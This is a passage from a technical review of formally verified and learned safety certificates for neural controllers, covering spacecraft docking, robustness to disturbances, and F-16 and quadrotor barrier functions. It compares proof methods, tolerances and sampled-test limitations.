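The second policy needed no repair, yet more than 4% of its simulated flights from a circle 130 m from the chief broke the speed limit. The proof covers only a single square on one side of the chief, so it does not apply to approaches from other directions. Covering those would require more runs and possibly more repairs.

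The proof also gives a useful upper bound on docking time. All the boxes had docked after somewhat more than 850 steps, or about 15 minutes. A deputy that flew from the farthest corner exactly at the speed limit would need about 8 minutes, so the bound is within a factor of two of the fastest safe flight. The bound from a single certificate was 116 days.

Kresse and colleagues replaced the competition's tanh network with a kind of policy that is easier to verify and earns about the same reward. Mandal and colleagues had made a similar choice when they reduced the network to 40 neurons. Changing the network is a good solution for an engineer who can choose the controller, but it does not help anyone who has to verify an existing one. The competition's problem remains open because Kresse and colleagues did not verify the original tanh network.

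### Learning the tube instead of computing it

Both the certificates and the repaired policies treat the deputy as a point that moves in a plane. A real spacecraft also has to line up its docking port and avoid hitting the rest of the target. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this fuller task in two versions, one with six state variables for motion and rotation in a plane and one with 13 for three dimensions.

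Their method learns a backward reach-avoid tube, which is the set of states from which some sequence of thrusts brings the deputy to the goal in time without a collision. Two functions define the task. The function g is zero or negative in the goal, and ℓ is zero or negative inside the obstacle. Each possible flight gets a score:

score = the larger of g at arrival and the highest value of −ℓ up to arrival

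The value V(x, t) is the lowest score that any flight from state x can achieve in the time left after t. For example, a flight that reaches the goal with g = −0.1 scores −0.1 if it stays clear of the obstacle with ℓ at least 0.3, but 0.2 if it clips the obstacle and ℓ drops to −0.2. The tube is therefore the set of states where V is zero or negative.

This V describes what the best possible controller could do, whereas a certificate describes what one particular policy will do. Thorup and colleagues get a controller from V either by applying full thrust in the direction that lowers V fastest or by using V to evaluate the end point of a short planned flight.

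An exact V satisfies a differential equation that a computer can solve on a grid, but only for about five or six state variables. Thorup and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. The equation is little help in training far from the edge of the tube, so they add examples from model predictive control, a method that simulates possible thrust sequences and keeps the best. They also gradually lengthen the flights, continuing after each stage only if the network's error on fresh examples is small enough.

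They call this cycle "train–verify–refine", but the verification step only tests sampled states. The network has three layers of 512 neurons with sine activations, so it is far larger than the docking certificates and harder for a neural network verifier to bound. Training took about 12 hours for the planar task and 28 hours for the full one. The learned tube covers only the last 10 seconds before docking. Outside the tube, the controller still follows the slope of V, and a separately learned safety filter takes over if the deputy gets too close to the target.

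For the planar task, Thorup and colleagues compared the learned tube with a grid solution, which they computed by treating movement and rotation as separate problems. The edges matched closely in the slices they plotted. The full task has 13 variables, too many for a grid solution, so the evidence for it comes from simulated flights from random starting states.

In both tasks their controllers docked more often than the other learned controllers they tested, including one trained with reinforcement learning designed for reach-while-avoid tasks. They gave every baseline the safety filter, so the comparison does not show how safe reinforcement learning would be without it. These results are measured success rates and do not prove that the controllers are safe.

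### What another team can check

The methods leave behind different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it needs | What it establishes | What another team can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov barrier certificates | A second network trained with each policy | Safe docking from rest within ±11 m | Each certificate and its thresholds, over one step |
| k-induction, Mandal and colleagues | A simple measure of progress | Progress within ±25 m, but not docking or safety | 71 regions and the value of k for each |
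| Reachability with repair, Kresse and colleagues | A policy with one fixed action per cell | Safe docking from 70 to 120 m along each axis | The repaired policy and the boxes at each step |
| Learned tubes, Thorup and colleagues | Many simulated flights and a day or so of training | Measured success in six and 13 dimensions | The network and further simulations |

A certificate is the most compact proof, consisting of a network of 60 neurons and a few thresholds. Another team can check it with a different verifier without knowing how it was trained. Its value at a new state also shows whether the proof covers that state. The boxes of a reachability proof take up far more space, and checking them means repeating hundreds of calculation steps, but each step is simple and needs no neural network verifier.

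The repaired policies also handle rounding better. Kresse and colleagues widen their boxes to allow for rounding errors, or check that a calculation is exact. They also verified the same circuit that runs on the spacecraft. Their proof covers the moments between decisions, which the docking certificates leave out. This omission is minor for this task, because the speed limit changes by less than 0.001 m/s during a one-second step.

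The two successful methods could be combined. Kresse and colleagues' program made most of its repairs near the dock, where the chain of certificates already provides a verified policy. A table-based policy could fly the long approach and hand over to that verified policy about 10 m from the chief. The proof would then have to show that every box reaches the outermost certificate's region, instead of the much smaller docking square. Neither team has tested this combination.

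## Certificates that hold when the dynamics are disturbed

The docking proofs assume that the deputy has a mass of exactly 12 kg, that its thrusters produce exactly the force the policy commands, and that the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations describe its motion perfectly. A real spacecraft meets none of these assumptions. For example, its mass falls whenever it fires its thrusters. A certificate can still hold if the errors are small enough. The size of error it can tolerate depends on how much its value falls at each step and how steeply that value varies between states.

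### How much error a certificate can absorb

Suppose V falls by at least ε on each modelled step and has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states. If an error moves the next state by at most δ, V is at most Lδ higher there than the model predicts. V therefore still falls by at least ε − Lδ, and the proof holds as long as Lδ is less than ε.

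In the earlier one-dimensional example, the craft's distance goes from x to 0.8x at each step, and V(x) = x has a steepness of 1. V falls by at least 0.1 per step outside the goal, so the craft can tolerate any error below 0.1 per step. If a steady push adds 0.05 to the distance at each step, a craft at 0.6 moves to 0.53 and then to 0.474, which is inside the goal. If the push is 0.1, the craft moves to 0.58, then 0.564, and approaches 0.5 without reaching it.

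Only the ratio ε/L matters, because multiplying V by ten multiplies both ε and L by ten. The logarithmic certificate for the same craft falls by 0.223 per step and has a steepness of up to 2.5, so the rule allows errors below 0.089. The craft can still tolerate any error below 0.1. The rule gives a lower limit because it uses the maximum steepness of V everywhere.

For the original docking certificates, the verified decrease was 10⁻⁷. If V changes by 1 per m/s of velocity, the rule covers velocity errors of less than 10⁻⁷ m/s per step. At full thrust, a 14-milligram error in the deputy's mass is enough to cause a larger velocity error, and the thruster would use more than 14 milligrams of propellant in one second. The certificates may tolerate far larger errors, but Mandal and colleagues did not prove that they do.

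### A decrease condition for every nearby state

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, extended the docking certificates to cover such errors. They keep the start and unsafe conditions and strengthen the decrease condition:

V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, and for every state y within δ of f(x, π(x))

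In the experiments, δ limits the error in each state variable separately. With δ = 0.01, each of the deputy's position coordinates can be off by up to 1 cm and each velocity component by up to 1 cm/s, all at the same time. The error can change from step to step or always point in the same direction.

The earlier proof still works because V falls by at least ε wherever the craft ends up within the permitted distance, so the craft is safe and must eventually reach the goal. Errors do not build up in the proof, because each step starts from the state the craft actually reached and the policy responds to that state. In reachability analysis, however, the computed set must grow to include every permitted error.

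Wang and colleagues also prove the steepness rule, which turns an ordinary certificate into a robust one with a smaller decrease. The rule requires V to have no jumps, but a filtered certificate jumps at the edges of the unsafe set and the goal. An error of a millimetre per second can push the deputy over the speed limit and abruptly raise V, however flat the network is. An error may also leave the deputy just outside the goal when it should have just entered, and V could be higher there than before the step. The rule is therefore reliable only for steps that stay clear of both edges. Wang and colleagues use filtered certificates, but their reported tolerances do not depend on the rule because they checked the robust condition directly with Marabou.

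### Three ways to train a robust certificate

Wang and colleagues tried three changes to the training losses and kept the rest of the counterexample-guided loop.

**Adversarial training** looks for the worst error at each sampled state. A program takes a point near the modelled next state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises V, staying within δ of that state. The loss then penalizes the networks unless V falls by at least ε between the sampled state and the point found. The search must be repeated for every sample each time the networks change, and it can miss the point where V is highest.

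**The neighbourhood bound** replaces the search with a calculation. It adds Lδ to V at the modelled next state and requires the decrease to hold for that larger number. This is fast and, apart from the jumps described above, cannot miss a bad point. But it is pessimistic, because the program calculates L by multiplying together the most that each layer's weights can stretch an input. The certificate has four sets of weights, so if each can stretch an input by a factor of 1.5, L is about 5, even if the four together never stretch any input that much. The loss then requires a larger decrease than the condition needs.

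**The steepness penalty** keeps the original decrease loss and adds a penalty when L exceeds a chosen limit. The limit is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues searched for the lowest one that worked, and each attempt required another training run. For docking, training succeeded with a limit of 1 but did not finish within 12 hours with a limit of 0.8. A flatter certificate is harder to train because V can fall by ε on each step only if the state moves by at least ε/L.

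Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the limit on the slope of the Lyapunov function V into the network, for example by dividing each set of weights by the most it can stretch an input. This removes the need for a penalty but restricts the functions the network can represent. Their method is for continuous time, where the robust condition depends on the slope of V at the current state instead of its steepest slope anywhere. The permitted disturbance can vary from state to state and affect only some variables. They prove that the vehicle ends up near its target and stays there, but their conditions do not include an unsafe set.

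### Results for the pendulum and the docking task

The docking experiment used the same 40-neuron policy design as before and a larger certificate, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. The deputy started at rest within 1 m of the chief along each axis. Wang and colleagues replaced the benchmark's speed limit, which is about 0.2 m/s at this range, with a fixed limit of 0.5 m/s along each axis, so their proofs allow the deputy to approach more than twice as fast as the benchmark does.

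The other task was to bring a nearly upright pendulum closer to vertical without letting it fall. Its policy had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Marabou cannot exactly represent the sine in the pendulum's motion, so Wang and colleagues enclosed the curve between straight-line pieces.

They compared the three methods with ordinary training. For each task they used the largest ε for which an ordinary certificate would train, 0.01 for docking and 0.005 for the pendulum. The docking value is 100,000 times the one verified in the original work, so even the baseline had a much larger margin than the original certificate.

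To measure robustness, they ran Marabou repeatedly with different values of δ until they had found the largest one it could prove, to within 10⁻⁴. For this test, V only had to fall by 10⁻⁶. The main results come from single certificates, and an appendix gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

| Training method | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, five runs | Docking, main result | Docking, five runs |
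|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 ± 0.0012 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 ± 0.0009 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 ± 0.0004 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 ± 0.0010 |
| Neighbourhood bound | 0.0033 | 0.0062 ± 0.0022 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 ± 0.0016 |
| Steepness penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0072 ± 0.0017 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 ± 0.0012 |

The improvement of "up to 4.6 times" in the abstract refers to the pendulum, whose tolerance rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084. This is a 460% increase, to 5.6 times the original value. But the baseline in that comparison was unusually poor. Over five runs, the steepness penalty raised the pendulum's tolerance by a factor of only 1.7, and adversarial training did slightly better. The docking result is more dependable because the steepness penalty nearly doubled the tolerance in both comparisons.

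Checking the robust condition directly gave larger tolerances than the rule would have. With ε = 0.01 and a steepness of 1, the rule would have guaranteed a docking tolerance of at most 0.01, whereas Marabou proved 0.0172. For the pendulum, the rule would have given at most 0.0017 instead of 0.0084.

The larger ε also shortens the guaranteed docking time. If V ranges from 0 to 1 outside the goal, a decrease of 0.01 per step guarantees docking within 100 steps when the model is exact, compared with 10 million for the original certificates. At the largest certified error, however, the guaranteed decrease is only 10⁻⁶ per step, and the limit rises to a million steps.

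Wang and colleagues then simulated flights from 10,000 starting states with errors larger than the certified ones, choosing the error at each step that raised V the most. With docking errors of 0.03, the policies trained with the neighbourhood bound or the steepness penalty succeeded every time, compared with 51% for adversarial training and 41% for ordinary training. At 0.05, the neighbourhood bound and steepness penalty policies still succeeded in 86% and 83% of flights, while adversarial training fell to 17%, below the ordinary policy's 34%. Adversarial training had used errors of only up to 0.01, which did not prepare the policy for much larger ones. On the pendulum, adversarial training did better than the other methods, with 89% success at an error of 0.01, compared with about 70% for the neighbourhood bound and steepness penalty and 39% for ordinary training.

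When the errors were random instead, every policy succeeded in every flight on both tasks, even at 0.05, so testing with random noise alone would have shown no difference between the methods.

These success rates are hard to compare because each policy faced errors chosen to raise the value of its own certificate. A policy could score well because its certificate was a poor indicator of the most harmful error. Searching directly for errors that make each policy fail would avoid this problem.

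In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained docking certificates with a required decrease of ε = 0.001 instead of 0.01. The certified error fell from 0.012 to 0.003, and success at an error of 0.03 fell from 100% to 11%. Training for a larger decrease is simple and appears to help at least as much as the choice among the three methods.

### Mass, thrust and time steps

These tolerances can be converted into errors in thrust or mass. Full thrust on one axis changes the deputy's velocity by 0.083 m/s in one step, so a tolerance of 0.0163, the five-run average for the steepness penalty, covers a thruster that is almost 20% too strong or too weak. If mass is the only error, the same tolerance covers a deputy of about 10.0 to 14.9 kg. The ordinary certificates cover a thrust error of about 10%.

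Leaving out the orbital equations would change the velocity by only about 0.001 m/s per step. All these errors count towards the same limit, so a certificate cannot cover both a 20% thrust error and a large mass error.

Calculating motion in discrete steps can add another error. For docking it adds almost none, because the linear equations have an exact solution when the thrust is constant. The pendulum model uses steps of 0.05 seconds and updates the angle with the velocity at the end of each step. If the velocity changes steadily by 0.2 radians per second during a step, the calculated angle is off by 0.005 radians, which uses up most of the pendulum's tolerance.

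In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) let the actuator error grow with the command. This describes a faulty thruster better than a fixed limit, which allows the same error even when the thruster is off. They studied a pendulum whose motor torque could be wrong by up to 25% of the commanded value, and they gave the verifier the size of the error as an extra input. Training the certificate and the controller together increased the certified area of starting states by 35% over the initial design. An older method based on matrix inequalities certified only a tenth of the final area, but it took about two seconds instead of nearly two hours.

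The same idea could apply to docking if the verifier treated the mass as an unknown between, say, 11 and 13 kg. Li and colleagues give a suitable condition for α,β-CROWN. It allows a disturbance to raise V when V is low, as long as V falls when it is high. For example, V might fall by 10% at each step while a disturbance adds up to 0.05. V then settles at or below 0.5, and if it starts below 1, it stays below 1. This proves that the vehicle remains in the region where V is below 1, but not that it reaches a particular goal.

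### Sensor errors, delays and failed thrusters

Wang and colleagues list errors in observations and in the controller's output as future work. Their theorem covers errors from any source that move the next state by no more than δ, but applying it to a given fault requires showing that the fault stays within that limit.

The effect of a sensor error depends on how sharply the policy responds to its inputs. If the thrust changes by 10 newtons per metre, an error of 1 cm in the measured position changes the thrust by 0.1 newtons and the velocity by 0.008 m/s, which is about half the docking tolerance. If the policy switches abruptly from full thrust in one direction to full thrust in the other, the same error could change the velocity by 0.167 m/s. The steepness penalty does not prevent this because it applies only to the certificate. Wei and colleagues limit the steepness of both the certificate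 and the policy.

An error in measuring the target can also change which states are safe. *Fuel-Efficient Control Barrier Function-Embedded Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026) deals with a rotating target whose orientation is uncertain. Its controller narrows the permitted approach corridor as the uncertainty grows, so that the spacecraft stays within the true corridor.

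A delay can have a larger effect. If each thrust command takes effect one second late, the deputy may still be thrusting forwards when it should be braking, and the velocity error can again reach 0.167 m/s, ten times the tolerance. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, predict what the state will be when the command takes effect and choose the command for that state. They add a margin for prediction errors. One could instead include the delayed thrusts in the state and train a new certificate, but this would raise the number of state variables from four to six.

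A thruster that fails completely can cause an error of 0.083 m/s, five times the tolerance, and one that sticks at full power can cause twice as much. The spacecraft would need to detect the failure and switch to a policy with its own proof. For some failures no such policy exists, because the deputy can no longer brake in time.

### Random disturbances and wrong models

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which gives a small probability to arbitrarily large disturbances. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that a system with such noise will almost surely leave any bounded safe region if it runs forever. A proof of permanent safety is therefore impossible, but a vehicle may still be very likely to reach its goal before it leaves the region.

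A stochastic certificate proves a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle reaches its goal safely. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and must fall on average outside the goal. If V is at least 100 on every unsafe state, the vehicle reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 99%. If more than 1% of flights reached an unsafe state, the average of V would be above 1, which is impossible because V starts at no more than 1 and falls on average. Kong and colleagues obtained full proofs for systems with up to five state variables, one more than planar docking has. For ten variables, they could show only that the conditions hold outside a small part of the state space.

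A robust certificate can give a similar guarantee for a short flight. If the noise in each state variable has a standard deviation of one-fifth of δ, the chance that any of the 400 errors in a 100-step docking flight exceeds δ is about 1 in 4,400. However, the proof must also show that the flight is short, and a decrease of 10⁻⁶ per step is too small to show this.

Both kinds of certificate still depend on a description of the disturbance, and that description may be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that no controller is robust to unspecified errors of any size. A team can measure mass and thrust before launch, but a leaking valve or an unexpected load could take the spacecraft outside the range the proof covers.

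The certificate can help detect errors larger than δ in flight. If the certificate is robust and the sensors are accurate, a rise in V on even one step before the deputy reaches the goal means that the error exceeded δ. A chained docking controller already calculates most of its certificates on board, so this check would need little extra computing.

Random disturbances make a wrong model harder to detect, because V can rise on some steps even when the model is right. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a monitor that places imaginary bets against the certificate. In the paper's example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target on each step or, with 25% probability, slips back by the same amount. Suppose the monitor's balance starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.375 after each slip and by 0.875 after each forward step.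 At the expected slip rate, the bets make no money on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the balance reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the robot runs. If the true slip rate is 50%, the balance typically takes about 32 steps to reach 20.

The alarm may come too late to prevent an accident, and it does not specify what the vehicle should do next. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses flight data to update the model when a payload or the wind changes how an aircraft moves. The controller is more cautious while the updated model is uncertain, and its safety guarantee holds with a stated probability if the disturbance changes smoothly.

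## Learned certificates for the F-16 that are trained but not fully proved

The proofs so far cover small systems, mainly a docking spacecraft with four state variables. A standard simulation of the F-16 fighter has 16 state variables and much more complicated equations of motion. Researchers have trained controllers and barrier functions for this aircraft and tested them on sampled states, but have not proved that they work from every state.

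### Flying low without hitting the ground

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ground collisions are the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. Hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. Automatic collision avoidance systems monitor the terrain and the aircraft's path, and when they predict a crash they roll the wings level and pull up.

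*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) trains a controller for a harder version of this task. A simulated F-16 flies north along a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high and must settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet. A state is unsafe if the aircraft is below the ground or outside the corridor, or if its angle of attack, sideslip or pitch is outside the range in which the simulation is valid.

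The aircraft also has to stay at the target altitude. The standard used for the docking certificates doesn't require this, so a steep dive would meet it on passing 150 feet, just before the aircraft hit the ground.

The 16 variables are the airspeed, two airflow angles, three orientation angles, three rotation rates, three position coordinates, the engine's lag and three quantities that the low-level flight controls track. So and Fan added a seventeenth, a flag that marks when the aircraft leaves the valid range. The policy sets the throttle and three targets for the low-level controls.

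The exact check used for docking relies on the deputy's linear dynamics, but the F-16 model contains sines, cosines, products of state variables and lookup tables for aerodynamic forces. The simulator evaluates this model four times in each 0.05-second step. A verifier would have to enclose every curve between straight lines, as Wang and colleagues did for the single sine in their pendulum, and the errors would build up. The number of variables is a bigger problem, because cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for docking and 10¹⁶ for the F-16.

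### Training with a cost budget

In the docking task, a small penalty for unsafe states left some violations, and a large one could teach the policy to stay away from the goal. So and Fan replaced the penalty with a budget. They use a function h that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere, and a cost that grows with the distance from the target altitude. For a budget z, each flight gets a score:

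score = the larger of the highest h during the flight and (total cost − z)

The policy is trained to minimize the score. A score of zero or less means the flight was safe and stayed within the budget. Suppose the highest h is −0.1 and the total cost is 3. With a budget of 2, the score is 1, and the policy can lower it only by reducing the cost. If the budget is 5 instead, the score is −0.1, and the policy has to stay farther from danger to lower it. So and Fan trained one policy on a range of budgets, then trained a second network to choose the smallest sufficient budget for each state.

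They compared it with policies trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), with and without a penalty, and with a method that adjusts the penalty automatically:

| Training method | Safe flights | Flights that settled at the target altitude |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 92% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 66% | 74% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9% |
| Automatically adjusted penalty | 83% | 1% |
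| Fixed budget of 0 | 79% | 84% |
| Fixed budget of 1.8 | 86% | 2% |
| Budget chosen for each state | 82% | 84% |

The chosen budget was the only setting that came close to the best results in both columns. With it, the policy was unsafe in 18% of flights, but the flights began at random states, and some of these were probably impossible to recover from. However, the policy with a fixed budget of 1.8 was safe in 86% of flights, so at least 3% of the starts were survivable but led to failure with the chosen budget. So and Fan attribute these failures to small errors in the network that chooses the budget.

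The two columns also list settled flights and safe flights separately. More flights settled than were safe, so some that settled broke a limit on the way. The share that both settled and stayed safe could be anywhere from 67% to 82%.

### A barrier from the policy's own future

Later in 2023, *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, by So, Serlin and colleagues, showed how to obtain a barrier function from any policy. Let V(x) be the highest value that h ever takes when the policy flies the aircraft from state x. If V(x) is zero or less, the flight is safe forever. V cannot rise during the flight, because every state ahead of a later point was also ahead of the earlier ones. Under this policy, an aircraft that starts in the set of states where V is zero or less therefore never leaves it.

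For example, suppose an aircraft is descending towards ground at altitude zero, and let h be minus its altitude in metres. The policy pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 10 m/s² until the descent stops, then flies level. From a descent speed of s it loses s²/20 metres, so during the descent

V = s²/20 − altitude

If the aircraft is at 600 m and descending at 100 m/s, it will lose 500 m before levelling out at 100 m, so V is −100. One second later it is at 505 m and descending at 90 m/s, and V is still −100. If it had started at 400 m at the same speed, V would have been +100 even though the aircraft was still well above the ground, because this policy could not level it out before it hit the ground.

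The safe set depends on the policy. If the pull-up were half as strong, the aircraft would lose 1,000 m from the same speed, and V at 600 m would be +400. A positive V therefore means that this policy fails, but a better one might succeed.

Simple hand-made barriers often don't account for the limits of the controls. For example, a rule that lets the aircraft descend by up to half its altitude each second allows only slow descent near the ground, but at 600 m it permits 300 m/s, and the stronger pull-up would then need 4,500 m. For a similar two-variable system, So and colleagues find that the only valid rule of this form forbids any movement towards the boundary.

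Unlike a Lyapunov barrier certificate, V proves safety but not arrival at a goal, because in the example it stays constant instead of falling by a fixed amount at every step. It can still serve as a safety filter, which lets another controller fly freely while V is well below zero and intervenes as V approaches zero. So and colleagues prove that, with an exact V, the filtered controller is safe when it starts from any state where the original policy was safe, and possibly from more. They can then treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its V and repeat the process. On a two-variable system, two rounds were enough to cover almost all of the largest possible safe set.

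For the F-16, nobody can write V as a formula, so a neural network has to learn it. The training program records short flights under the policy. For each starting state, the target is the larger of the highest h recorded and the network's estimate of V at the last state. A network that returned 1,000 everywhere would match these targets perfectly. To prevent this, So and colleagues reduce the weight of the distant future early in training and gradually restore it.

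The network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons. A separate simple controller handled the throttle, and the unsafe region was defined by altitude alone. In the test, the filter had to override a controller that commanded a nose-first dive into the ground. It prevented the crash from a much larger set of starting states than the other methods did, including two other kinds of learned barrier and a hand-designed one. The evidence is a plot of a two-dimensional slice of the state space, with no success rate reported.

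So and colleagues also tested the method on two quadcopters that had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle. The original policy flew them in circles and ignored both requirements. In simulation, two rounds of training brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90% below the next best method. The team then flew two real drones with a walking robot as the obstacle, and the filter kept the drones clear of the robot and within range of each other.

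Later work does more of the calculation during flight. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) constructs robust filters from policies at runtime, and Singletary and colleagues simulate a backup manoeuvre forward from the aircraft's current state. Simulating the policy on board removes the network's errors in estimating V, but the result still depends on how accurate the simulation model is.

### Robust Lyapunov-barrier functions from 2021

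The earlier paper *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) used one learned function, V, for both safety and reaching the goal. V must be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, at most a constant c on a chosen safe set, and above c on the unsafe set. At every state other than the goal, some control action must also make V fall at a rate of at least λV, where λ is a positive constant.

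To allow for an uncertain mass, they required the same action to work for both the lightest and the heaviest vehicle, which covers every mass in between because the equations of motion are linear in 1/mass. During flight, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one an ordinary controller would choose.

Four of the seven test problems involved aircraft or spacecraft. Dawson and colleagues compared their method with a form of model predictive control that allows for disturbances:

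| Task | State variables | Success, learned function | Success, predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor hovering near the ground | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Drone hovering with a learned model of ground effect | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Quadrotor in a plane with obstacles | 6 | 83% | 53% |
| Satellite approaching from a required direction | 4 | 100% | 39% |

Success meant staying safe, except in the obstacle task, where the quadrotor also had to reach the goal. The learned controller took 8 to 19 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, while predictive control took 187 to 316 milliseconds. That was longer than predictive control's 100-millisecond control period, so Dawson and colleagues ran its simulations slower than real time.

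The learned function's 100% results in the first two rows are weaker than they look, because all the flights in each hovering task began from the same state and only the mass changed. The theory also assumes unlimited control, although the software can include limits.

So and Fan later tested this method on a simple two-variable problem. It kept at least 96% of flights safe, but at most 18% settled at the goal. They suggest that training can reduce the loss without improving the controller. For example, if V rises by 0.1 where it should fall, dividing V by 100 reduces the violation to 0.001 without changing the direction of V's slope. The threshold c prevents the network from shrinking V everywhere, but V can still become almost flat near the goal.

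### What sampled tests leave open

Dawson and colleagues say that they did not exhaustively verify their functions. So and colleagues stress that they cannot claim any safety guarantee without verification.

Dawson and colleagues plotted where the decrease condition failed. The largest violation was 0.00019 for the hovering quadrotor and less than 0.055 for the satellite. Each plot varied two position coordinates and set all other variables to zero, so it covered only stationary vehicles. Checking all nine of the quadrotor's variables at the same spacing would have taken more than 10²⁶ points.

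Random sampling covers all the variables at once and gives a statistical bound. If a million fresh random states include no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million states violate the condition. The states used in training do not count towards this bound, because training adjusted the network to fit them.

In 16 dimensions, a region that is wide in every variable can still contain very few of the samples. A region that spans 40% of the range of each variable takes up 0.4¹⁶ of the state space, or about 4 parts in 10 million. A million random samples would miss it about 65% of the time. Flights are also not spread evenly over the state space. If every approach to the target altitude passes through the same small region, a violation there could affect all of them.

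Errors near the edge of the safe set matter most. If the true V is +20 at some state and the network returns −5, the filter will treat the state as safe even though the aircraft can no longer avoid failure. An error of the same size deep inside the safe set would do no harm.

Dawson and colleagues defend their functions with the theory of almost Lyapunov functions, under which a system can still be stable if the decrease condition fails only in sufficiently small regions, although V may rise for a while and the certified set has to shrink. This is a reasonable explanation for the good simulation results, but a proof would need an upper limit on the size of those regions, which their plots do not provide. They accept that good test results do not replace rigorous verification.

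Sampling can produce a proof if there is a limit on how fast the condition changes between samples. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at one state, and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, then the condition holds everywhere within 0.01 of that state. Enough overlapping neighbourhoods like this would cover the state space, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Another option is a generalisation bound from learning theory, which limits the probability of a violation at a new state drawn in the same way as the samples. It has the same weakness as the million random states.

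There are still good practical reasons to use these functions. Grid methods cannot handle 16 variables, and hand-made barriers may require more control authority than the aircraft has. A filter that prevents most crashes is valuable even without a proof, if it rarely causes new ones. Engineers should treat such a filter like any other tested component and report how often it fails, from which starting states and under what disturbances. The F-16 plot does not show these figures.

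### How far exact checking has come

A program that verifies a barrier function in continuous time must bound the network's slope as well as its value, because the slope determines whether a control action moves the aircraft towards the safety boundary. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each of many flat pieces, so early exact methods checked every piece along that boundary, which was slow. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) trains networks to have fewer pieces along the boundary and reduces the computation each check needs. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for validity, so the same algorithm can prove a barrier valid or invalid.

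The F-16 barrier uses tanh neurons, whose curve has no straight segments. Researchers had mostly verified such networks with solvers like dReal, which search for a state that satisfies a logical formula. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a much faster method. Like α,β-CROWN, it uses linear bounds and splits any region where they are too loose to be conclusive. It bounds the network's slope as well as its value, and its regions are simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents).

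The method verified all six test networks, while dReal verified two:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time, linear bounds | Regions examined | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 seconds | 1,432 | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 seconds | 3,554 | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25 seconds | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 seconds | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 seconds | 4,608 | not applicable |
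| 64, 64 | 2,147 seconds | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Each row is a different control problem, and none is the F-16. One is a cart that balances a pole, a system normally described by four state variables. Networks with two layers of 64 neurons took between 2 seconds and 36 minutes, so the difficulty depends heavily on the system as well as on network size.

The F-16 network has only about twice as many weights between its hidden layers as the largest network in the table, so its size alone should not rule out verification. The 16 state variables are a more serious obstacle. Dividing each variable's range into four parts gives 4.3 billion regions, which would take 35 days to check at the speed of the slowest run in the table. Four parts would probably still be too coarse. Vertovec and colleagues used an old consumer graphics card, so better hardware would help, but each time the parts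 are halved, the number of regions grows by a factor of 65,536. The program would also need reliable bounds for the aerodynamic tables.

Researchers are also changing how they produce candidate certificates. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose them, and a solver or the proof checker Lean then verifies them. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a training loss that reaches zero only when the barrier is proved valid. As in certified training, the program calculates the loss from bounds on whole sets of states. Suppose the barrier must be at most zero on the initial states, and the program can show only that it is at most 0.3 there. The loss is then 0.3, even if the true maximum is −0.1, and training continues until the bound is at most zero.

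The program treats the unsafe states the same way. It must enclose the states where the barrier equals zero again after each training update, because they move as the network changes. When the total loss reaches zero, every condition holds everywhere and the barrier needs no separate verification. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. The method applies to systems without a free control input, so engineers would first have to combine the F-16 model with a particular policy and then look for a barrier for the combined system.

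## Quadrotor controllers with a proved region of attraction

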